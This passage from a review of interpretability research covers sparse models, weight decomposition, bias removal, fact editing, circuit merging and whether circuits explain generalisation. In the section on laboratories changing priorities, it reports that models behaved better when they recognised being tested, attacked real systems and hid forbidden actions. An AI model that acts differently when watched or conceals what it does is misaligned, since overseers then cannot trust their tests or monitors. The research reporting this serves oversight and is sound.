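Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, because its business is explaining how AI models work. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying the company, which already had Anthropic's backing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire and Transluce among four organisations that will evaluate its models, so both of the main groups promoting neurons have ties to OpenAI. This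 is a good reason to want independent replications, and inneratom-ai plans to replicate the 90% estimate.

### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models whose weights are mostly zero, to make their computations less tangled than an ordinary model's. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

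The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that performed each task well enough. The nodes are single neurons, single entries of a head's query, key or value vectors, and the points where a component reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. Each edge is one weight. These units are much smaller than heads, so the node and edge counts can't be compared with the 26 heads in the circuit for the Mary-and-John task.

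In one task, a piece of text begins with a single or a double quotation mark and the model has to close it with the same kind. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP block writes two numbers to the stream. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that there is a mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
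2. A head in layer 10 uses the first number as its key and the second as its value.
3. At the end of the text, the head's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the number that gives its type.
4. A positive result raises the logit of a double mark, and a negative result raises that of a single mark.

With made-up numbers, suppose the query is 5, the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens, and the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark. The opening mark receives e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 4) = 148.4 ÷ 152.4 = 97% of the attention, so the head outputs 0.97 for a double mark and −0.97 for a single mark.

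The four main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues hope that researchers could find such a circuit by following its connections, without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits have more connections. One that counts brackets has 283 on its main parts and over 1,200 more on parts that the researchers left out of their description.

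The bracket circuit is the best evidence that the researchers understood what they found. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. It does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and checking whether the average is high enough. This method should fail on long nested lists, because two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The full model did fail on such lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment caused the opposite error, and the model closed a simple list with two brackets.

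Across the 20 tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model could not easily compensate. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a competitive model.

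They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP block. As part of the training, they swapped one model's activations for the other's partway through a run and penalized the output for differing from the dense model's.

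To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar change made it more likely to end a line with a colon, though the effect was weaker. These tests of two hand-picked signals in a small model show that the sparse model can help find useful directions in the dense one, but not that the two have the same circuits. A bridge is also a kind of sparse autoencoder, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, so it can lose information as other sparse autoencoders do.

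A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether single weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted. It examines one of OpenAI's sparse models, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the ordinary model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's tests, but this was not true of the dense models.

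### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Single weights in a dense model may be the wrong unit for the same reason that single neurons might be. Some researchers therefore look for parts of the weights that are easier to interpret than individual weights. In 2025, Bushnaq and Braun helped develop two methods for this, attribution-based parameter decomposition and its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition. Both represent a model's weights as a sum of simple components and are designed to make the model rely on as few of them as possible for each input.

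In a small invented example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of one component with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and another with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first component outputs (0, 0) on the input (1, −1), so removing it doesn't change the result. The second outputs (0, 0) on the input (1, 1). Each input uses only one component, even though all four numbers in the original matrix matter to both inputs.

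This kind of decomposition, unlike an autoencoder, divides up the computation itself. The components add up to the original weights, so a good decomposition leaves no error term when all of them are active. Finding components that correspond to separate mechanisms is difficult because a matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies the approach to circuit discovery. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* still treats finding an interpretable way to divide up a dense model's weights as an unsolved problem.

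### What would settle the choice

The bracket circuit suggests a better way to compare kinds of unit than by circuit size. Researchers could take one ordinary model and one behaviour, assign a team to each kind of unit, and ask every team to predict new inputs on which the model would fail. A larger circuit that helped predict these failures would rank above a small one that predicted nothing beyond the prompts used to find it. The teams should also run the random-weights check from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can mislead.

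Learned features would have to predict the failures without relying on error terms, and with autoencoders or transcoders in every layer the circuit uses. For neurons, the main test is whether short descriptions remain accurate on unusual text and for the weaker activations that Goodfire set aside. Supporters of neurons would also need to explain how attention moves information between them, and to say in advance when a group of neurons must count as one unit.

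Sparse models have already passed a test of this kind, but mostly on their own behaviour. To show that sparse models can also explain ordinary ones, researchers would need to use a bridge to find a mechanism in a much larger dense model and confirm it there by other means. Weight decomposition would have to recover known mechanisms from a dense language model, such as the copying and inhibition heads in GPT-2, and produce nearly the same components when researchers repeat the training.

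None of these tests would show which unit is best for finding subroutines. To find out, researchers would need a pair of tasks like the sums and calendar questions. The right unit should be the same in both, and changing it should not affect unrelated tasks.

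## Using circuits to repair and shrink models

Repairing a model is a practical test of how researchers have divided it into parts. If they have chosen the parts well, removing a faulty one should correct the fault without affecting other abilities. Marks and colleagues tried this with the features in their sparse feature circuits, using a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender.

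### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The classifier read a short biography and decided whether the person was a professor or a nurse. The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a dataset that lists each person's profession and gender. For training, Marks and colleagues used only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly and training did not favor words about work over words like "he" and "she". Most ways of correcting such a bias need some examples that break the pattern, such as female professors, but this training set had none.

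The classifier averaged the residual stream from the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M over all the tokens in a biography, then applied logistic regression. Training it did not change Pythia's weights. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, it predicted the right profession only 61.9% of the time. Its predictions matched the person's gender ("professor" for men, "nurse" for women) 87.4% of the time.

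Marks and colleagues call their repair method SHIFT, for spurious human-interpretable feature trimming. It works as follows:

1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data. A biography has no obvious corrupted version, so the researchers estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. This gave a circuit of 67 features.
2. Have a person judge each feature, by looking at the passages where it is most active and the words whose probabilities change most without it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women.
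3. Set those features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the logistic regression on the same biased biographies, with the features still at zero.

The table shows results on the balanced test set, in per cent. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time. The last column shows the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Method | Right profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
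|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Remove 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Remove 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ideal: train on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck is an existing method that describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". SHIFT did better even without retraining, and closed

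(88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 ÷ 31.1 = 86%

of the gap between the original classifier and the ideal one. Removing the same number of random features had essentially no effect. The researchers' judgement was also good. When they instead used the balanced labels to pick the 55 features with the most influence on gender, overall accuracy was the same and the worst group did less well.

Removing features helped less in the larger Gemma 2 2B, where the researchers judged 43 of the circuit's 46 features irrelevant. Accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, possibly because some of the removed features also carried useful information about the profession. Retraining then raised it to 95.0%, the same as the ideal classifier.

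Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Human raters scored interpretability from 0 to 100, and the classifier's most important features averaged 81.5, while its most important neurons averaged 36.0. But these "neurons" were entries of the residual stream or of a block's output vector. SHIFT might work better with the hidden units inside MLP blocks, which give far smaller circuits.

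### Was the test too easy?

A few pronouns and titles reveal the subject's gender in most biographies, and a repair that only removes those words does not need a circuit. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tests whether SHIFT's repair works mainly this way on Pythia-70M. Ten of the 55 removed features came directly after the token vectors, before any attention or MLP block. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

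The post also reports a simpler repair, deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies before training. With this repair, a classifier that read an early layer of Pythia reached 93.7%, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. A classifier that read the layer Marks and colleagues used reached only 86.5%, still far better than the original classifier.

The main advantage Marks and colleagues claim for SHIFT is that a person inspecting features could discover that gender is the problem, whereas someone deleting gendered words has to know this already. However, they built the bias into the training data themselves, so the experiment does not show that people would notice a bias they weren't expecting. The post recommends harder tests, such as making a model that grades answers reward correctness without also rewarding flattery, which could not be done by deleting a list of words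 alone.

SHIFT's repair used only the features in the circuit, not the connections between them, so the result supports using interpretable features more than it supports tracing whole circuits.

A profession classifier also performs only one task, so an imprecise repair can do little damage to other abilities. A general language model may need to recognise that a name is usually a woman's without assuming that the woman is a nurse. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether these abilities can be separated in Gemma-2-9B. They removed sparse autoencoder features selected by attribution, which reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions without making the model worse at recognising the demographic associations of names. For stereotypes about education, removing features selected by correlation worked better. This experiment comes closer to testing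 specificity than SHIFT does, because it measures a related ability that the repair should preserve.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that editing a model where it stores a piece of information can be a poor way to change that information.

The researchers located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model they studied assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the token vectors for "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured the share of the lost probability that came back, called the tracing effect. A large tracing effect suggests that those layers supply the fact.

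To change facts, they mainly used ROME, a method that alters the second matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Its developers had used average results from causal tracing to decide which layers to edit. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by how far it raised the probability p of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

(p after − p before) ÷ (1 − p before)

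Tracing where a model stores a fact did little to predict which layers were best to edit. Across 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer and close to zero in most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well in early-to-middle layers even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere.

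However, the scores varied little, with an average above 96% in every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer therefore probably explains so much of the variation mainly because edits to the last layer often fail. But Hase and colleagues report the same result with other editing methods, measures and models, so these failures cannot easily explain all of it.

They also tried a task closer to causal tracing, in which they edited the model to produce the true answer from the noisy prompt. Tracing then helped predict whether an edit would succeed, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

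One explanation is that an edit can add a new answer to the residual stream without removing the old one, and it succeeds as long as the new answer has more influence on the output. Locating the old answer therefore doesn't show where adding a new one would be most effective. Similarly, when Merullo and colleagues repaired GPT-2 Medium's performance on a colour task, the heads they changed were not the ones that identified the object in question.

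Causal tracing also gives much less detail than a circuit. It tests several adjacent layers together and does not trace how a fact reaches the output. The result is a reason not to assume that localisation methods will guide repairs, but it does not show that a detailed circuit would be equally unhelpful.

### Searching for the repair itself

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by searching for components that correct a mistake when altered, wherever the relevant knowledge is. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for errors in mathematics and medicine. It defines an error circuit as a small set of units whose removal fixes mistakes while preserving answers that were already right. The term "circuit" usually refers to units that perform a task, whereas these units interfere with one.

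For mathematics, Liu and colleagues started with school problems from the GSM8K benchmark that a model had got wrong. Another language model corrected each solution with as few changes as possible. They then froze the original model's weights and trained a mask over the rows of its MLP matrices. They trained the mask to make the corrected solutions more likely without making the model's existing correct solutions less likely.

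A model that writes its own solution may depart from the corrected one after a few words and then make mistakes that the mask's training did not cover. The researchers therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the masked model attempted each problem several times and they adjusted the mask to favour the attempts that scored better. They then switched units back on in groups wherever this did not hurt the results. The units still off formed the error circuit, and the researchers fine-tuned only those units' rows of weights in the original model.

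Fine-tuning the mathematics circuit, which contained 1.40% of the units, raised accuracy on a set of difficult problems from 6.0% to 75.5%. Fine-tuning a medical circuit of similar size raised accuracy from 0% to 81%. The starting figures are low because the researchers built these sets from the models' mistakes. Accuracy on GSM8K as a whole rose from 80% to 91%. Across the repairs, the models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance on eight other benchmarks.

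Ordinary fine-tuning came within 3 percentage points of this result on GSM8K, so most of the 11-point gain did not depend on finding a circuit. Training only a small part of a model, whichever part it is, may also protect its other abilities. To show that the location matters, researchers need to compare training the circuit with training equally large random sets of rows. Hase and colleagues make a similar point about earlier editing studies. A successful edit in the recommended location is weak evidence for choosing that location unless edits elsewhere work less well.

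The mathematics repair also raised accuracy on a harder benchmark, MATH-500, from 75% to 78%. Repairing a shared subroutine should improve several tasks, but any extra training in mathematics might do the same. A stronger test would be to fix a fault in Llama's addition neurons using only sums, then check whether its answers about hours also improve. Such a repair would also need checks on unrelated tasks.

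Connections may be a better guide to editing than location. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it (artificially raising or lowering its activation) will change the model's behaviour. If larger studies confirm this, a circuit's edges would have a practical use they did not have in SHIFT.

### From a small circuit to a cheaper model

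Researchers normally find and test circuits by running the whole model with a mask, which saves no computation even if the task needs only 2% of the model's parts. When the replacement activations come from a corrupted prompt, they have to run the model on that prompt too, so testing the circuit takes more computation than using the model normally.

Deleting weights doesn't automatically help either. Multiplying a vector by a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a million multiplications. If a mask sets 99% of the weights to zero and the remaining 10,000 are scattered around the matrix, a standard program still performs all one million multiplications, most of them by zero. Removing 900 complete rows would reduce the number to 100,000, even though it deletes only 90% of the weights. Scattered zeros save time only if the software and hardware can skip them efficiently, and the program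 must also store the positions of the remaining weights.

The saving also depends on how much of the model the circuit covers. Llama's 28 addition neurons are all in one of its 32 MLP blocks. Deleting the rest of that block would remove only about 3% of the model's MLP computation, and could damage anything else the block does. Gao and colleagues' sparse models have much smaller circuits, but they take far more compute to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability.

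*CircuitTree* (October 2026) comes closer to building a working system out of small circuits. In HuBERT, a transformer that processes speech, Wei and colleagues found 39 circuits, one for each of 15 English vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit performs a single task, such as detecting whether a recording contains a particular vowel. They aimed to combine the circuits into a system that transcribes syllables made of one consonant and one vowel, in either order.

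As described earlier, plain unions of these circuits worked badly, partly because some keep far more of the weights than others. Wei and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each circuit's mask for a given matrix by

(geometric mean of the circuits' densities) ÷ (this circuit's density)

where density is the fraction of entries that the circuit keeps. If two circuits keep 2% and 18% of a matrix, the geometric mean is √(2 × 18) = 6%. The sparse circuit's mask is multiplied by 3 and the dense circuit's by one third, so the dense one no longer dominates.

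The algorithm then goes through the matrices one by one, merging the circuits' masks for a matrix only if every circuit still recognises its own sound almost as well as before. It merges circuits in pairs first, then in groups of four, and so on. If two vowels can share a matrix but a larger group cannot, the two continue to share it. For the 15 vowels, merging this way gave 81.8% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for separate circuits and 77.9% when the researchers added one vowel at a time. A classifier that used all of HuBERT reached 86.4%.

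The system transcribes a syllable by using another circuit to detect whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, then using the vowel and consonant trees to identify the sounds. Merging the circuits reduced accuracy only slightly, from 66.0% with 39 separate circuits to 64.8%.

Only 30.3% of the matrices are common to all the phonemes. The paper's figure of 99.5% also counts matrices that only some of the phonemes share. Different sounds therefore still need different versions of most matrices, and the system probably has to run parts of HuBERT repeatedly to check for each sound.

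The saving in weights was also tiny. For the vowels, merging reduced the density from 1.13% to 1.10%, a relative reduction of less than 3%. Wei and colleagues showed that circuits can be combined without losing much accuracy, but they did not measure whether the combined system runs faster or uses less memory.

The researchers did not test a language model. The merging algorithm could probably work on one, since HuBERT is also a transformer, but it needs a separate accuracy score for every circuit it merges. Such a score is easy to define for a yes-or-no question about a vowel but much harder to define for an open-ended reply. The researchers also decided by hand how to divide a syllable into parts and in which order to run them, and nobody knows the equivalent of phonemes for most of what a language model does.

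### Two laboratories change priorities

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that they would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress on tasks with a clear result.

One reason they give is that AI had advanced quickly, which created new problems and opportunities. The other is that interpretability had already produced useful results from a very incomplete understanding of models, while a nearly complete understanding still seemed far away.

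For example, researchers at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to misbehave in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests but had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a direction that represented this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They could do this without knowing which heads and neurons produced the direction.

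The DeepMind team had been less successful with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. Nanda and colleagues say they spent too long improving measures such as how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, without knowing what level of accuracy would make them useful. They learned more from practical tasks. For instance, they had expected a classifier that used a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things researchers had not thought to look for, which is also the best argument for SHIFT.

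Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, and do not want everyone to stop trying. One critic in the comments on the post went further, arguing that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The choice between these views depends partly on how soon dangerous AI might arrive, because research that becomes useful only in twenty years may come too late.

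Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on splitting models into interpretable components and explaining how these interact, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The main reason is that safety staff need help with current models. They have relied partly on reading a model's written reasoning, but this becomes less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult,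 while tools that translate internal activity into text have progressed faster. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

These decisions are judgements about how best to spend researchers' time, and neither team claims that models lack circuits. Anthropic's reasons also support continuing some of the older work. A monitor can flag a behaviour even if no one knows how the model produced it. But to remove the cause without breaking something else, an engineer needs to know which parts of the model produced the behaviour and what other tasks use them.

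## Whether circuits explain generalisation

Knowing which parts of a model produce a behaviour might also help researchers predict how the model will perform on untested inputs. The hypothesis is that a model handles a new kind of input because it applies a circuit it learned on other inputs, and fails when it uses a different circuit or one that works only on a narrower range. Similarly, someone who has learned column addition can add pairs of numbers they have never seen together, which they could not do if they had only memorised a hundred sums.

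If circuits explain generalisation, a model that uses the same circuit for many versions of a task should do well on more of them. Performance on unseen inputs should also improve at about the same time as a generally useful circuit forms during training. Both predictions concern correlations, so they could hold even if something else, such as the overall quality of the model, produced both the circuit and the good performance. To explain generalisation, researchers also need to show that changing the circuit changes how the model handles new inputs.

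### Comparing circuits across kinds of sum

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, argues that a model cannot learn a separate procedure for every length of input. It has limited room, so beyond some length it would fail. Sun therefore measures how much a circuit changes between versions of a task, or subtasks. For each subtask s, every edge e gets a score equal to the average change in the performance metric L when the edge is ablated:

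cₛ(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

The similarity between two subtasks is the rank correlation of their edge scores, which is 1 if the edges rank in the same order for both subtasks and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Circuit stability is the average similarity over pairs of subtasks, with more weight given to common subtasks. If there are several ways to divide up the task, circuit stability is the lowest of their averages.

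Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks, one for each combination of digit lengths from one to eight. Linking subtasks with a similarity of at least 0.6 produced about five groups. One group contained sums of two equally long numbers, and another contained sums whose first number was much longer. At a cutoff of 0.4 there was only one group, so all the sums had some important edges in common.

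A model that treated a + b as equal to b + a should be equally accurate in either order. Gemma got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% when the shorter number came first. Length alone does not explain the errors either, since accuracy was 48% for two seven-digit numbers but 28% when the second number had six digits.

These results fit the hypothesis, but similar circuits did not guarantee similar accuracy. The circuits for adding two seven-digit numbers and two eight-digit numbers were in the same group, yet accuracy fell from 48% to 22%. Gemma got 94% of two-digit sums right, so with a constant error rate per digit it should get 0.94⁴ = 78% of eight-digit sums right. Repeating one slightly unreliable step more often therefore would not explain the whole decline. Either the circuit works less well on longer numbers or the similarity measure misses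 differences that affect accuracy.

Sun's second case tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the answer. But phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits with and without brackets, and adding them lowered its performance by 40%. With "and", brackets can change the answer. For example, "not (True and False)" is true, while "not True and False" is false. The circuits also differed for these expressions, but accuracy was steadier. Sun concludes that more stability is not always better. This is reasonable, but a researcher then has to know which inputs need the same procedure before using stability to predict failure.

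The third case tested chain-of-thought prompting, which shows a model worked examples of reasoning so that it writes out its own steps. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sport, such as one about a footballer scoring a touchdown, were plausible. Chain-of-thought prompting raised both accuracy and circuit stability. However, the task had no obvious subtasks, so Sun divided the questions into five random groups. Higher stability between random groups shows that the circuit varies less from one set of questions to another, but it does not show that the circuit carries over to a new kind of question. Writing out intermediate steps could also improve accuracy for reasons other than circuit stability.

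### The same sum in digits and in words

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the link between circuits and accuracy. They gave 13 models the same additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. To find each format's circuit, they compared pairs of problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22 and scored each MLP neuron by how much it affected the model's preference between its own two answers. This works even when both answers are wrong. They took the top 1% of neurons as the circuit.

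| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that two circuits of 100 neurons would share about 25. For Italian, they would share about 13.

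The correlation across models is the weakest part of the evidence, because there are only 13 models and a better model may have both more overlap and higher accuracy. Comparing problems within one model holds model quality fixed. For English, the digit circuit's influence was significantly higher on correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models. Models almost always failed when the circuit's influence was low, and they did better but still often failed when it was high.

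De Varda and colleagues checked that this did not come from errors in attribution patching by patching the circuit's activations from a plus problem into the matching minus problem. The size of the effect also predicted which problems the model solved, much better than the effect of random neurons did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit's effect improved this prediction even after accounting for the model's uncertainty about its next token. But uncertainty was the stronger predictor for Spanish and Italian.

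The experiment shows that the digit circuit affects the model's answers to worded problems, but not that using the circuit more would correct wrong answers. A model that fails to decode "quarantaquattro" may have nothing useful to pass to its addition neurons, and their low influence would then be a result of that failure. Naganna and colleagues' copying of activations between formats did not settle this either. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why overlap predicts accuracy.

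Image classifiers show a similar correlation. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, found a circuit for each class of object in each of several visual styles. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 classifiers, its rank correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar styles was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that compares activations. They prove that their estimate of the score becomes reliable with enough styles, but they assume that a higher score goes with better generalisation and support this only with experiments.

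### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

A part of a network can predict how the network will generalise without contributing to that generalisation. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* Two rules always gave the same answer on the training data. One accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the other also requires correct nesting. The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule, so a network's answers on strings like it show which rule the network has learned.

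Some networks had attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and these networks were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on the nesting rule fell, as expected, in networks with one type of these heads, but it rose in networks with another type. Heads of the second type had been interfering with the nesting rule, even though networks that had them were more likely to apply it.

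The same change reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, though it substantially affected the new ones. Most circuit studies run their ablations on prompts similar to those used to find the circuit, so they could miss components that matter mainly when the input is unusual.

### Sudden generalisation on modular addition

Observing a network during training can show whether a circuit appears when the network starts to generalise. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, recount a well-known example. A small network learned modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit, as minutes do at 60. At first it seemed only to memorise its training examples, but after much more training, its accuracy on unseen examples suddenly rose.

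Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how such a network gets its answers. It adds angles on several circles, much as Llama does. To get a number back, it gives the highest score to the candidate answer that fits best on all the circles together. For example, a made-up network might add minutes using only two circles, one turning seven times as fast as the other. For 45 + 30, the right answer is 15. Each circle scores a candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum.

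| Candidate | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.995 | 0.743 | 1.738 |
| 32 | −0.208 | 0.995 | 0.787 |

The slow circle barely separates 15 from 16, and the fast one barely separates 15 from 32, but combining them clearly identifies 15. The method works for any pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data, so it explains why the network gets unseen sums right.

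Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit developed gradually before accuracy on unseen examples jumped, and that the jump came as the network lost its memorised answers. A general circuit can therefore exist for some time before it determines the network's output.

### When induction heads form

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, form early in training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Induction heads appeared in most of the models soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with the 2 to 5 billion that Olsson and colleagues had found. Immediately afterwards, the models could continue a range of years with a later year. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models improved on the Mary-and-John task or just before.

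The heads are among the main contributors to these tasks, so the timing supports the idea that they made the improvement possible. But many other things change in the same early period. A stronger test would be to prevent the heads from forming and check whether the ability still appears.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, explain part of the timing mathematically. They trained transformers with two attention layers on sequences such as "ab gh a", where the next token should be "b". A network can solve this with an induction head or, if "a" is usually followed by "b", by memorising the pair. It learned to memorise first. The memorised pairs then reduced the gradient that trains the induction head to a fraction

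r + (1 − r)v

of its original size. Here r is the share of prompts that end in a rare token, for which the network has no memorised pair, and v is the share of the others where the usual continuation is wrong. If r is 10% and v is 20%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the induction head learns from little more than a quarter of the original signal. Repeating the relevant pair in the prompt has the opposite effect, increasing the gradient roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions.

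On this account, a general circuit forms because the data contain cases that memorisation cannot handle. Ablations confirmed that the induction head and the memorised pairs produced different kinds of answer. Musat and colleagues also trained the network with only four adjustable quantities, three for the induction head and one for memorisation, and it learned much like the full network. Their proofs depend on simplifying assumptions, including fixed value matrices, and their experiments use small networks without MLP blocks.

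They also found that a network with three layers of one head each can build an induction head from any two layers, and that its random starting weights determined which two it used. Two networks can therefore generalise in the same way with different heads.

### The same algorithm in different heads

The heads that carry out an algorithm can change even within one training run. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Head 5.9 promoted the next item in a sequence until near the end of training, when it lost this function and head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes.

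Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too. For each step of the Mary-and-John circuit, they measured the effect of ablating the responsible heads as a share of the effect of ablating every component that could influence that step. After the circuit had formed, these shares stayed fairly steady and were generally above 50%. Models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used broadly the same steps, although the smallest did not use duplicate-token heads.

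This complicates the use of circuit stability as a measure of generalisation. Sun's method compares edges, so it would count a change of heads as instability even if the algorithm stayed the same. Sun defends this by arguing that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms is simpler and should generalise better. But the Pythia models kept their performance while the heads changed. Li and Subramani also found high consistency in OLMo-2-1B before the model had learned anything useful. The evidence for a stable algorithm is limited to one task in one family of models.

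### Features shared across languages

If a model uses the same circuit in several languages, what it learns in one may help it in the others. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three attribution graphs after the researchers removed minor features.

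Interventions gave stronger evidence. When the researchers suppressed the features for "opposite" and activated features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot" in the right language. These results show that the shared features can control the answer. They are weaker evidence of how much the features normally contribute, because swapping "opposite" for "synonym" required activations about six times the normal strength.

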